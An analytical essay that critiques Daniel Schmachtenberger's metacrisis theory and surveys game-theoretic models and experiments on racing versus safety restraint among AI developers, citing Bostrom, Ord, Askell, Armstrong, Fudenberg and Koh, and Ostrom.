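Competition is much older than humanity, and it hasn't destroyed the living world. Schmachtenberger explains why in a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*. Mutations affect all animals at roughly the same rate, so as some lions get faster, some gazelles do too, and neither gets far ahead. Tools break this balance because people can improve them much faster than other species can evolve. A lion that suddenly became a thousand times faster would eat all the gazelles and then starve. Tools also make people far less equal than lions are. The strongest lion is perhaps twice as strong as an ordinary one, while a president with nuclear weapons can kill vastly more people than a citizen can.

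The biology is slightly oversimplified, since predators can destroy their prey without tools. Brown tree snakes, which reached Guam by accident in the 1940s, wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. But this example supports his main point that a sudden mismatch in power is dangerous.

Schmachtenberger argues that people can't simply decline a harmful technology if it gives a competitive advantage, because using it or something comparable becomes compulsory. He illustrates this with a thought experiment about the plough in a 2023 interview on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification. To plough, people must castrate, yoke and whip oxen. A people who believe in the spirit of the buffalo might refuse to treat an animal that way. They would then grow less food, have fewer children and survive fewer bad winters than their neighbours who plough, and the neighbours would eventually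 take their land.

This multipolar trap is why Schmachtenberger rejects the advice to turn away from technology, although he shares many of the worries behind it. People who take that advice lose their influence over what happens next.

The plough is a favourable case for his argument because it roughly concerns survival, the advantage is large, and the losers' land is worth taking. Many technologies confer smaller advantages, and many rivals can't or won't conquer those who abstain. For example, South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, and no neighbour took its land.

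### Damage as a by-product of success

The fullest statement of the damage premise is *Development in Progress*, a long article from the Consilience Project, which Schmachtenberger co-founded. *Part I* opens with Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors who found in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. The additive also put lead, a nerve poison, into the air of every city with cars, and the last country to ban leaded petrol for ordinary cars did so only in 2021. The article cites an estimate that lead exposure killed 5.5 million people through heart disease in 2019.

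The article makes the general claim that the world's worst problems come from people achieving goals that were too narrow. Schmachtenberger gives Hagens the example of an agency that fights world hunger, whose budget and managers' jobs depend on how many people it feeds. If it feeds them with fertiliser that ruins the soil and kills life in the sea, everyone involved may mean well, but nobody's target includes that damage. The Consilience Project calls this kind of progress immature, and holds that a change should count as progress only if the people making it have looked for its side effects and dealt with them as far as they reasonably can.

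Leaded petrol is a good example of the damage, but it fits less well with the conclusion that civilisation must be reformed first, because governments got rid of it country by country using ordinary regulation. They took far too long, which supports the premise that industries bend the rules. Still, the average level of lead in American children's blood has fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s.

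The article also disputes the evidence that life has improved, and doubts whether global poverty is falling at all. On the World Bank's usual measure, the share of people in extreme poverty fell from more than a third in 1990 to about a tenth in 2019. That measure is open to dispute, but the article's argument doesn't depend on disputing it. The article could support the damage premise by showing that side effects grow with technological power, even if people have also gained a great deal.

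During their interview, Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, raised the possibility that liberal democracy might instead only need repair. Governments could get money out of politics, charge companies for the harm they do to others, and learn from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage shared resources well.

Schmachtenberger replied that this is formally impossible. He argues partly that a strong incentive to cause harm is like an empty niche in nature, which something will eventually fill. If a law stands in the way, the people who would profit use their money to change it. That often happens, but "formally impossible" is a claim about every case, and Sweden has taxed carbon emissions since 1991 even though many of its industries have reasons to object. Money's tendency to corrupt law is a reason to expect repairs to be difficult, but he needs a much stronger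 argument to show that they can't work.

### The two bad attractors and the third

In the study of changing systems, an attractor is a state towards which a system tends to move. If the system is pictured as a ball rolling among basins, an attractor is the bottom of a basin. The Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022), which introduces two interviews, names chaotic breakdown and authoritarian control as the two futures Schmachtenberger considers most likely. In its summary of his view, the Center for Humane Technology (2021) illustrated oppression with China's digital authoritarianism and chaos with the West's failure to regulate its markets.

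P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* explains that catastrophe and dystopia are connected because escaping one pushes people towards the other. Suppose a cheap kit let anyone make a dangerous virus at home. If governments did nothing, somebody would eventually release one. If they watched every home closely enough to prevent it, they could also watch everything else, and a future government would probably do so.

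The third attractor is a stable future that avoids both. Schmachtenberger imagines a civilisation that gets stronger under stress and whose members take part in its decisions. In the Center for Humane Technology's account, an educated public would hold the power to manage global risks and would have technology designed to help it think. Schmachtenberger has pointed to an early example in Taiwan's use of online tools to find agreement among citizens.

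An attractor is a state that the world would tend to move towards and stay in, starting from roughly where it is now. It is easy to describe a society that is both safe and free, but nobody has shown that this "third attractor" meets that definition. Taiwan's experiments are encouraging, but they ran inside one small democracy. Nor has anyone shown that the two bad futures are attractors, or that there are only two. Countries have lasted for long periods with imperfect police, partial surveillance and an occasional disaster. Schmachtenberger would say that growing technological power makes this unstable, which may be right but is a prediction.

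Schmachtenberger's own plough argument is a bigger problem. If people who give up a competitive advantage lose to those who keep it, a cooperative civilisation will lose to any large group that stays outside it. He recognises this and says that humanity as a whole must learn to live without an outgroup. But the transition can't begin with everyone at once. The first countries to join would need to stay strong enough to protect themselves from the rest, which means continuing the rivalry they are trying to end.

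### Why AI would speed everything up

Schmachtenberger argues that people already pursue narrow goals with great intelligence and too little wisdom, and that AI amplifies this problem as well as being a danger itself. P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* quotes him as saying that AI puts this narrow intelligence on a "completely unbound, recursive exponential curve". An AI system that helps its owner find oil faster or sell more advertising will also increase the unintended damage from those activities.

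The speed of AI adoption is part of the worry. He told Hagens that people had taken up large language models, the technology behind chatbots, faster than any earlier technology. Rival companies rushed out their own versions and other businesses built products on them, so the technology is now very hard to withdraw. Hagens compared AI to a turbo button in a video game. It makes the economy more efficient, and he expects efficiency to increase total consumption because cheaper processes open up new uses. Economists accept that such rebounds occur but disagree about how often they cancel the whole saving.

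AI also seems to make both bad attractors more likely. It could help a small group make a weapon or a government read everyone's messages. But Schmachtenberger also includes AI tools among the things that might help groups reach better decisions. AI's effect depends on the goals people give it and the institutions they use it in.

If the intentions of AI systems' owners are part of the problem, people who succeed in making the systems do what their owners intend would make the problem worse. Schmachtenberger therefore says that only institutions and economies already in the service of wisdom could bind AI adequately. That seems too strong. A system that ignores instructions would be dangerous even in a wise civilisation. One that reliably follows them can still do harm, but a court or regulator can at least hold somebody responsible for the instructions.

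### Rowson's version: culture and the inner life

Jonathan Rowson of Perspectiva accepts much of this but thinks it does not go far enough. According to Wilberg's *Metacrisis*, Rowson argues that the four inner patterns he maps are also the roots of collective action failures. Schmachtenberger has remarked that godlike technology needs the wisdom of bodhisattvas, the enlightened beings of Buddhism, and Rowson treats this remark as a plan for education.

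Schmachtenberger agrees that inner life matters but doubts that work on it can succeed by itself. If one AI company became wise and put safety first, a less scrupulous rival would release its products sooner and take the customers. Like Rutt, Rowson appeals to Ostrom, because the communities she studied overcame such problems.

Ostrom's evidence helps both of them less than they might like. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers used to fight over the best spots. They solved this by drawing lots for starting places and moving along by one place each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. Each fisher had a reason to watch for cheats, because a cheat would be taking his place. This counts against the idea that rivalry must end in ruin. But the fishers remained competitors, and there is no sign that they had to become wiser before the rule could work. Trust and shared norms helped such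 communities, as Ostrom stressed, but these are more ordinary than the spiritual change Rowson has in mind. Fishers in one bay can also see one another, which companies and states often can't.

Rowson is less confident than Schmachtenberger about the whole project. He has doubts about mapping the metacrisis because people disagree so deeply about what is real and how anyone knows it that any new map becomes one more thing to argue about. He also says he agrees with the writer Meg Wheatley that people can't change whole systems in the way they keep promising to. This modesty makes his version harder to refute, but also harder to use as an explanation. Others who look inward for the root cause are more specific. Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell blame modern ideas, such as the idea that humans are separate from nature, while Mark Gafni, Zak Stein and Ken Wilber, writing together as David J. Temple,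 diagnose a "global intimacy disorder". These can't all be the deepest cause, and none of these writers has proposed a way to find out which is.

### Moloch, the urn and risk factors

Three better-known ideas overlap with much of metacrisis theory. The closest is Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch", which describes multipolar traps and asks why competition hasn't already ruined everything. Alexander answers that spare resources and physical limits leave some slack, that competitors must still give customers and citizens some of what they want, and that people sometimes coordinate. He also saw that technology can remove the slack, so Schmachtenberger wasn't the first to connect rivalry with technology.

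Metacrisis theory adds damage to living systems to Alexander's account, and it gives more reason to doubt his solution. Alexander hoped that a superintelligent AI with human values would be powerful enough to end the competition. Schmachtenberger would probably see a single power that nobody can resist as uncomfortably close to the second bad attractor, however kind its intentions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar dilemma in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that such a world would survive only if it left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that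 condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would choose destruction even if it harmed them too.

Bostrom considers very intrusive policing and effective global government as possible safeguards, and discusses their dangers. He leaves open whether the urn of possible inventions contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Schmachtenberger assumes that it does, and adds that rivals keep developing new technologies because those who do so faster gain an advantage. He also doesn't accept policing and global government as a sufficient solution. This makes his remedy harder to achieve than Bostrom's, because even if states and companies stopped competing, a few people would still want destruction for its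 own sake.

Toby Ord's risk factors, from *The Precipice* (2020), are the most useful comparison. A risk factor makes many catastrophes more likely or worse without being a catastrophe itself. Ord's main example is war between great powers, which could lead states to build more dangerous weapons and neglect other dangers, even if humanity survived the war itself. He borrows the idea from public health, where smoking is a risk factor for heart disease, strokes and many cancers. He measures a risk factor by comparing total existential risk with and without it.

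Metacrisis theory adds the idea that many of these factors may have a common origin. It includes no measure of how much that origin contributes to risk, so it can't be used to estimate how much risk would remain if rivalry fell by half. For this reason, Schmachtenberger's writing can make partial progress look worthless. Partial progress can still matter, just as reducing smoking saves many lives without abolishing it.

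### Is a shared amplifier a shared root?

If lightning, a camper and an arsonist each start a fire in a forest during a very dry summer, the drought makes all three fires worse, and perhaps none would spread without it. But explaining why there were three fires would still require asking about lightning, campers and arson. The drought is a shared amplifier, and calling it the root of the fires would be misleading, even if watering the forest turned out to be the best precaution.

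Technology amplifies human-made risks much as Schmachtenberger claims. This is nearly true by definition, because people need a lot of power to cause a global catastrophe, and most of their power comes from technology. His claim that rivalry also underlies these risks is more informative.

Some risks don't seem to depend on rivalry. Midgley also led the development of CFCs, which replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. Scientists didn't recognise until the 1970s that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. A peaceful world with a single government would also have wanted safer refrigerators, and could easily have made the same mistake. An AI laboratory with no competitors could likewise misjudge what it had built. Someone might also release a virus out of hatred for humanity, not to gain an advantage over a competitor.

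Schmachtenberger could place the CFCs under his other generator function, since human-built systems were damaging a natural one. He could attribute the laboratory's mistake to a lack of wisdom, and the murderer's hatred to a sick culture. But each addition broadens the supposed root to include more of what can go wrong among people, until the things it covers share only a name. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that rivalry is a widespread risk factor. Rivalry gives companies a reason to shorten their tests and governments a reason to hide their accidents, and this can be true even if some catastrophes have other causes.

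A second problem is with the claim that catastrophe is inevitable while the generator functions remain. The intuition is that someone who keeps rolling dice will eventually lose, but this need not hold if the risk falls fast enough. If the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37%, and through five centuries less than 1%. If the yearly chance instead starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance of never having the catastrophe is about 82%, even though the yearly risk never reaches zero.

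These figures are invented, but they illustrate that leaving a root in place makes disaster certain only if piecemeal work can't keep reducing the yearly risk fast enough. Schmachtenberger argues that it can't, because technology keeps creating new dangers while people are still dealing with the old ones. Whether the new dangers arrive faster than people learn to manage them is an empirical question that can't be settled by the theory alone.

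### What could count against the theory?

The most promising test of metacrisis theory is whether suppressing one risk makes another appear in its place, as it should if one root produces them all. If rivals can restrain themselves for decades without a new risk appearing, that should count against the theory.

*Reality Check* (2025), from the Civilization Research Institute, which Schmachtenberger co-founded with Stein, offers some evidence of displacement. When regulators ban one of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, another takes its place. It also argues that Cold War arms agreements shifted competition from building more warheads to building better missiles. But it goes much further than these examples, claiming that there are "no historical precedents for any effective strategies" equal to the present risks, and that humanity's best efforts have done more harm than good.

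Most of its evidence consists of rising graphs. Pesticide use, fossil fuel use and the number of farmed animals have all grown despite the environmental movement. These graphs can't show what would have happened without the movement, and a reform can do a lot of good even while the total rises. Another graph shows the number of cancer cases worldwide, which would rise with a larger and older population even if nobody's own risk had changed. The claim that nuclear arsenals are thousands of times deadlier than at the start of the Cold War depends on starting the comparison when the United States had only a few bombs. The number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

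The document's way of counting also makes the theory hard to test. Under it, a failed reform confirms that the system is rotten, and a reform that succeeds by its own measure must have caused harm elsewhere, even if nobody has found it yet. For a fair test, the theory's supporters would have to say before a reform what harm they expect, where, how large and by when, and accept that its absence counts against the theory. The abolition of slavery would be a hard case for them, because Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 while many in the trade were still making money from it, and campaigners won the ban by concentrating on one evil at a time.

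### Immature culture and fallen empires

The cultural version of the theory, which is closer to Rowson than to Schmachtenberger, is roughly that technology and connection have made people more able to destroy themselves, but their culture isn't mature enough to manage that ability, so an existential catastrophe has become more likely. Culture here means people's hidden assumptions, symbols, values and ways of making sense of things.

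Critics from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, accept the beginning of the argument but question the part about culture. They say it groups too many things together. A society's values probably affect its survival more than its symbols do, and an argument that some assumptions are harmful doesn't show that everything grouped with them is harmful too. They also think the premise is unproved, since governments have cooperated when it mattered, for example on CFCs and chemical weapons. One could equally conclude that people already have the right tools and should strengthen them.

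Defenders reply that such criticism takes the modern outlook for granted. They argue that statistics on income and life expectancy leave out community, meaning and contact with nature, and that a society that tries too hard to raise a measure of welfare may stop improving welfare itself. They also say that the belief in inevitable rivalry comes from too much confidence in game theory. Critics doubt that modern life has caused a mental health crisis, since nobody can measure mental health well across centuries, and defenders respond by appealing to lived experience.

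The point about measures is fair, but someone can know from lived experience that she is anxious now without knowing whether a villager in 1700 was calmer. The reply about game theory doesn't address part of the objection, which is that a few ruthless actors can force everyone else to respond, whatever most people believe about human nature. If every request for evidence counts as a symptom of the modern outlook, no evidence could count against the premise.

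The strongest objection is that the theory's argument from history conflicts with its claim that culture is to blame. Defenders often argue that all earlier civilisations collapsed, so this one will too, and that its fall could be the last because it is global. Critics answer that if societies as different as Babylon, Rome and the Mongol Empire were all bound to fall, changing the culture won't help. But if culture does decide whether a society survives, the fall of societies with other cultures is little evidence that this one will fall.

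Unlike the cultural theorists, Schmachtenberger can say that the fallen societies had different cultures but the same rivalry. However, the authorities he mentions don't all agree with him about the cause. One of them, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, until the burdens of further complexity outweigh its benefits. That could happen to a society with no rivals.

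The examples also may not be cases of collapse. The Ottoman Empire was a state, and when it ended most of its people went on living in the same towns under other governments. If every change of regime counts as the death of a civilisation, then past civilisations have indeed all died, but most of their members usually survived.

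## What game theory says about races and restraint in AI development

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, rivals can reach the same bad result for different reasons, and a remedy that works in one case may do nothing in another. This is a reason to doubt that coordination failures are all alike and might share a cure, which is what metacrisis theorists suggest by placing them near the root of global risks.

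### The same race with different payoffs

Suppose two companies are developing powerful AI. Each can either restrain itself, by testing its systems thoroughly before release, or race. The payoffs below are invented and cover everything a company cares about, including the danger that an accident ruins it. Each company gets 4 if both restrain themselves and 2 if both race. A company that restrains itself while the other races loses its customers and gets 0. That leaves the payoff for a company that races while the other restrains itself.

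| A company's choice | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, when racing alone pays 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Race, when racing alone pays 5 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose two AI companies each choose between racing and restraint. Each gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A company that thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p expects 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is therefore better when p is above 2/3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can only catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare.

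The stag hunt has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither company would gain by changing its choice alone. In one, both companies restrain, and in the other, both race. Coordination failure in the strict sense means settling on the worse of two equilibria. If these companies are racing, each would willingly keep to a joint restraint once it existed, but would be worse off restraining alone.

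If racing alone instead has a payoff of 5, the expected payoff from racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. This is always higher than the 4p expected from restraint, so a company does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both companies to race. Game theorists call the result a failure to cooperate because there is no better equilibrium to settle on.

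In the stag hunt, both companies will restrain if each is more than 2/3 confident that the other will. Inspections build this confidence better than promises do, because even a company that plans to race does better if its rival restrains (it gets 3 instead of 2), and so has a reason to promise falsely. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone would not lead to restraint, because a company that learned its rival was restraining could get 5 by racing.

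In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint also requires different payoffs. Suppose a regulator fines each company 1.5 for racing. Racing alone now yields 3.5 and racing together yields 0.5, so restraint is the better choice when p is above 1/2. The fine turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each company still needs some assurance that the other will show restraint. Only a fine above 2 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.

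Repeated play can deter racing, as a fine would. If the companies play many rounds, and each restrains only until the other races, then a company that races gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round. Racing therefore brings no net gain if the chance of another round is at least 1/3. But this requires each company to see what the other did, and it fails if one round decides everything, as when a catastrophe ends the game and leaves nobody to retaliate.

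In another game, called chicken, trusting a rival to show restraint encourages a company to race. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 to a company, but racing together leads to a disaster worth −1 to each. A company would then race if it expected its rival to show restraint, and show restraint if it expected its rival to race.

In the loose sense, the bad outcome of any of these games is a coordination failure. The school run is probably a stag hunt, because most parents would let their children walk if the street were quiet. Overfishing is usually closer to a prisoner's dilemma, since a fisher gains from an extra catch even if everyone else holds back. Calling both "coordination failure" describes what they have in common but doesn't identify a common remedy.

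### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply this reasoning to AI companies. They were all working at OpenAI when they wrote it. In their general rule, a company should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone and d when both defect. Cooperation here means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. It doesn't require companies to stop competing on anything else.

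Under this rule, five factors make a company more likely to cooperate: more trust that the other will cooperate, a higher payoff from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse outcome from mutual defection. In the stag hunt above, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the right direction lowers the confidence a company needs to cooperate from 2/3 to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, no single change of that size makes restraint the better choice. Askell and colleagues likewise note that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse.

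They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum level of safety. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

Industries can sometimes regulate themselves. American nuclear plants have an industry body that inspects them and spreads good practice, and observers generally rate it above a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator backs the nuclear body and can impose real penalties. If so, the example supports changing the payoffs at least as much as building trust.

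Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they admit may be false. In many markets, latecomers do better because they can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. If that held for AI, racing while others held back would bring less benefit, and much of the problem would disappear.

### Racing to the precipice

Real developers choose how much safety to give up, and there are more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this choice.

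In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

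Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. On the other hand, it was going to win anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is

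1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity make disaster likelier. A higher μ makes it less likely, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If every team knows every team's capability, the danger depends on the best team's lead, Δ. When the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which would then be its chance of getting any payoff. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is how much less it values a rival's safe win than its own. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking if s is above Δ/e, so the leader can go no higher than that. When the top two teams are almost equally capable, safety falls almost to nothing.

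In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weak teams gamble. The authors' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, maximum capability μ, enmity e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
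| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The model's most surprising result is that complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives and is usually safer. But more information does not always increase the risk. As the last row shows, when enmity is fairly low and capability doesn't matter much, teams are safer knowing everything than knowing only about themselves. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others.

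The result is consistent with the advice to use inspections in a stag hunt, because the teams in this model learn how capable their rivals are, whereas an inspection would tell them whether their rivals are showing restraint. The teams also choose only once, so a team that discovers a close rival can respond only by taking more risk. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy about capability could hinder the trust that agreements need.

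*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that giving every team a payoff of zero after a disaster implies that the disaster hurts them all equally. The teams in this model therefore risk a disaster even though none of them would escape its consequences.

### When rivals can respond to each other

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and keep advancing their technology until they stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and each advance by the leading firm risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, a firm wants to continue whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The firms' problem can therefore change from competition to coordination as their technology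 becomes more dangerous.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, development ends no later than the point where a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stayed frozen. If firms learn of a stop only after a long enough delay, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Trust also matters because a firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops, and when trust is low, the firms always race to disaster.

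Better monitoring doesn't always help, though. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, then restore it once detection becomes even faster.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. The paper followed a September 2026 call by the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, for the industry to pace itself. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger while the most capable system stays within what the research can handle. Beyond that limit, the chance of disaster rises as capabilities get further ahead. Of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only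 pacing is when it is high. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Encouragingly, firms that care only about profit can restrain each other without a government. But "low" danger here means low compared with their profits. In the simplest version, where the risk beyond the limit is constant, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing as long as the yearly risk is below (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of racing speed, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race together. If profits grow by 6% a year and safety research moves at half of racing speed, this threshold is 3% a year, which adds up to a 45% chance of disaster over twenty years.

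Below that limit, the firms would choose to race even if they could sign a binding contract to pace, so there is no coordination failure between them. The conflict is between the firms and everyone else, and better coordination among the firms wouldn't resolve it. The model counts only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Pacing would be easier to support if the firms also cared about the losses to society.

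*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model, players race however large the catastrophe would be. In the extreme case where a rival is certain to release a dangerous system anyway and the disaster would hurt everyone equally, the size of the disaster doesn't affect whether a company would rather be first or second. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, a firm's restraint can affect what its rival does. Whether a large enough risk will stop a race therefore depends heavily on whether the racers can still influence one another.

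### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which punishing every developer who cuts corners helps only when the risk is in a middle range. Developers compete for a large prize. Working unsafely is s times as fast as working safely, but with some probability the developer has a setback and loses everything it has gained. Simulated developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

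In a short race whose final prize is far larger than any income along the way, two unsafe developers reach the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but they may lose it to a setback. Both would do better working safely if the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback, so if the probability is below 1 − 1/(3s), unsafe work still spreads as developers copy each other. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%.

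When the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers work unsafely although safety would be better for all of them, and regulation helps. Above 78%, they work safely without regulation. Below 33%, they all earn more by taking the risk, so a ban on unsafe work would make them poorer. If only the final prize counts, the range in which regulation helps contains both games from the example. Developers face a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67%, and from there to 78% they face a stag hunt in which too few of them trust one another.

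The model measures welfare by the developers' average payoff. The authors report the same limits when a setback also hurts the other developers, but the calculation leaves out people outside the race. If an unsafe system could harm the public, a risk of 20% would hardly be a reason to leave developers alone. The speed advantage of 1.5 is also an assumption. The paper is more convincing as a warning that a regulator needs to know how risky the work is, which nobody knows early in a technology's life.

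*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) suggests a way round this ignorance. Developers may sign a binding agreement to work safely, and only those who sign and then break it face a penalty, which slows their progress. Developers who refuse to sign can take risks freely, but many of those willing to sign will also take risks when competing against them. In the model, this protects useful risk-taking where the danger is low and increases safety where it is needed. The scheme still requires someone to detect violations, and letting a developer opt out is reasonable only if the danger it creates falls mainly on itself.

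Who competes with whom may also matter. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which summarises this line of research, reports that the conflict and the need for regulation both shrink when some simulated developers have many more connections than others.

### People in a laboratory race

Real people might not behave like the players in these models. To find out, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

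In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

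From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data supported neither of the predictions made before the experiment: that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The 10% group was added later and included a much larger share of South Africans than the 60% group, so the difference between 64% and 56% may not be due to the risk.

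The payoffs suggest that people do not race recklessly regardless of the danger. In a nine-round game at a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe expect about 7. But a player can do much better by choosing Unsafe just once against someone who always plays Safe. That single choice is enough to win the whole prize and carries a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected 99 units. At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who are always Unsafe expect slightly more than two who are always Safe (61 against 59), so they face no dilemma.

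The result in the paper's title is the weaker of its two main findings and comes from an exploratory analysis done after the original predictions had failed. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and this pattern was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. In the simplest version, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

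The stronger finding is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the simplest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice. This looks like retaliation, which can both sustain and destroy restraint in repeated games, but some of it may only reflect that certain pairs were more reckless from the start. The method planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, gave an estimate less than half as large as the comparable main analysis, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The paper warns that none of these figures shows the causal effect of one player's choice on the other's.

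The experiment also made each setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the results can't show how people would act if one player's mistake could ruin everyone.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested seven language models on the game, in races with two to five players. The models differed greatly from one another, and giving a model correct arithmetic or changing the format of its answers could change how it played later, even under the same rules. For now, simulated companies run by language models are therefore poor evidence about real companies.

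### Ostrom's commons

Field evidence is a better test of whether rivals have to race. Elinor Ostrom spent decades documenting communities that escaped the kind of trap described in "Meditations on Moloch".

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the fishers of Alanya, who took turns at the best fishing places, and the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The pasture lasted for centuries. Cheating was easy to detect because everyone knew how much hay their neighbours had.

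Ostrom objected that people often treat the prisoner's dilemma as a description of life. The prisoners can't talk to each other or change the rules, but villagers can do both. In laboratory commons experiments she ran with James Walker and Roy Gardner, groups whose members could fine one another but not talk wasted much of their gains on fines. Groups that could talk and then chose their own system of fines did far better, although under the simplest theory talk shouldn't help people who profit from breaking their word.

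She also reported failures. Fishers at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, also on the Turkish coast, were more numerous and more divided than those at Alanya, and they didn't find a lasting solution. These cases suggest that communities can escape such traps, but that goodwill isn't always enough. The successful communities usually had clear boundaries, monitoring that took little effort, penalties that began small and grew, and a say in their own rules.

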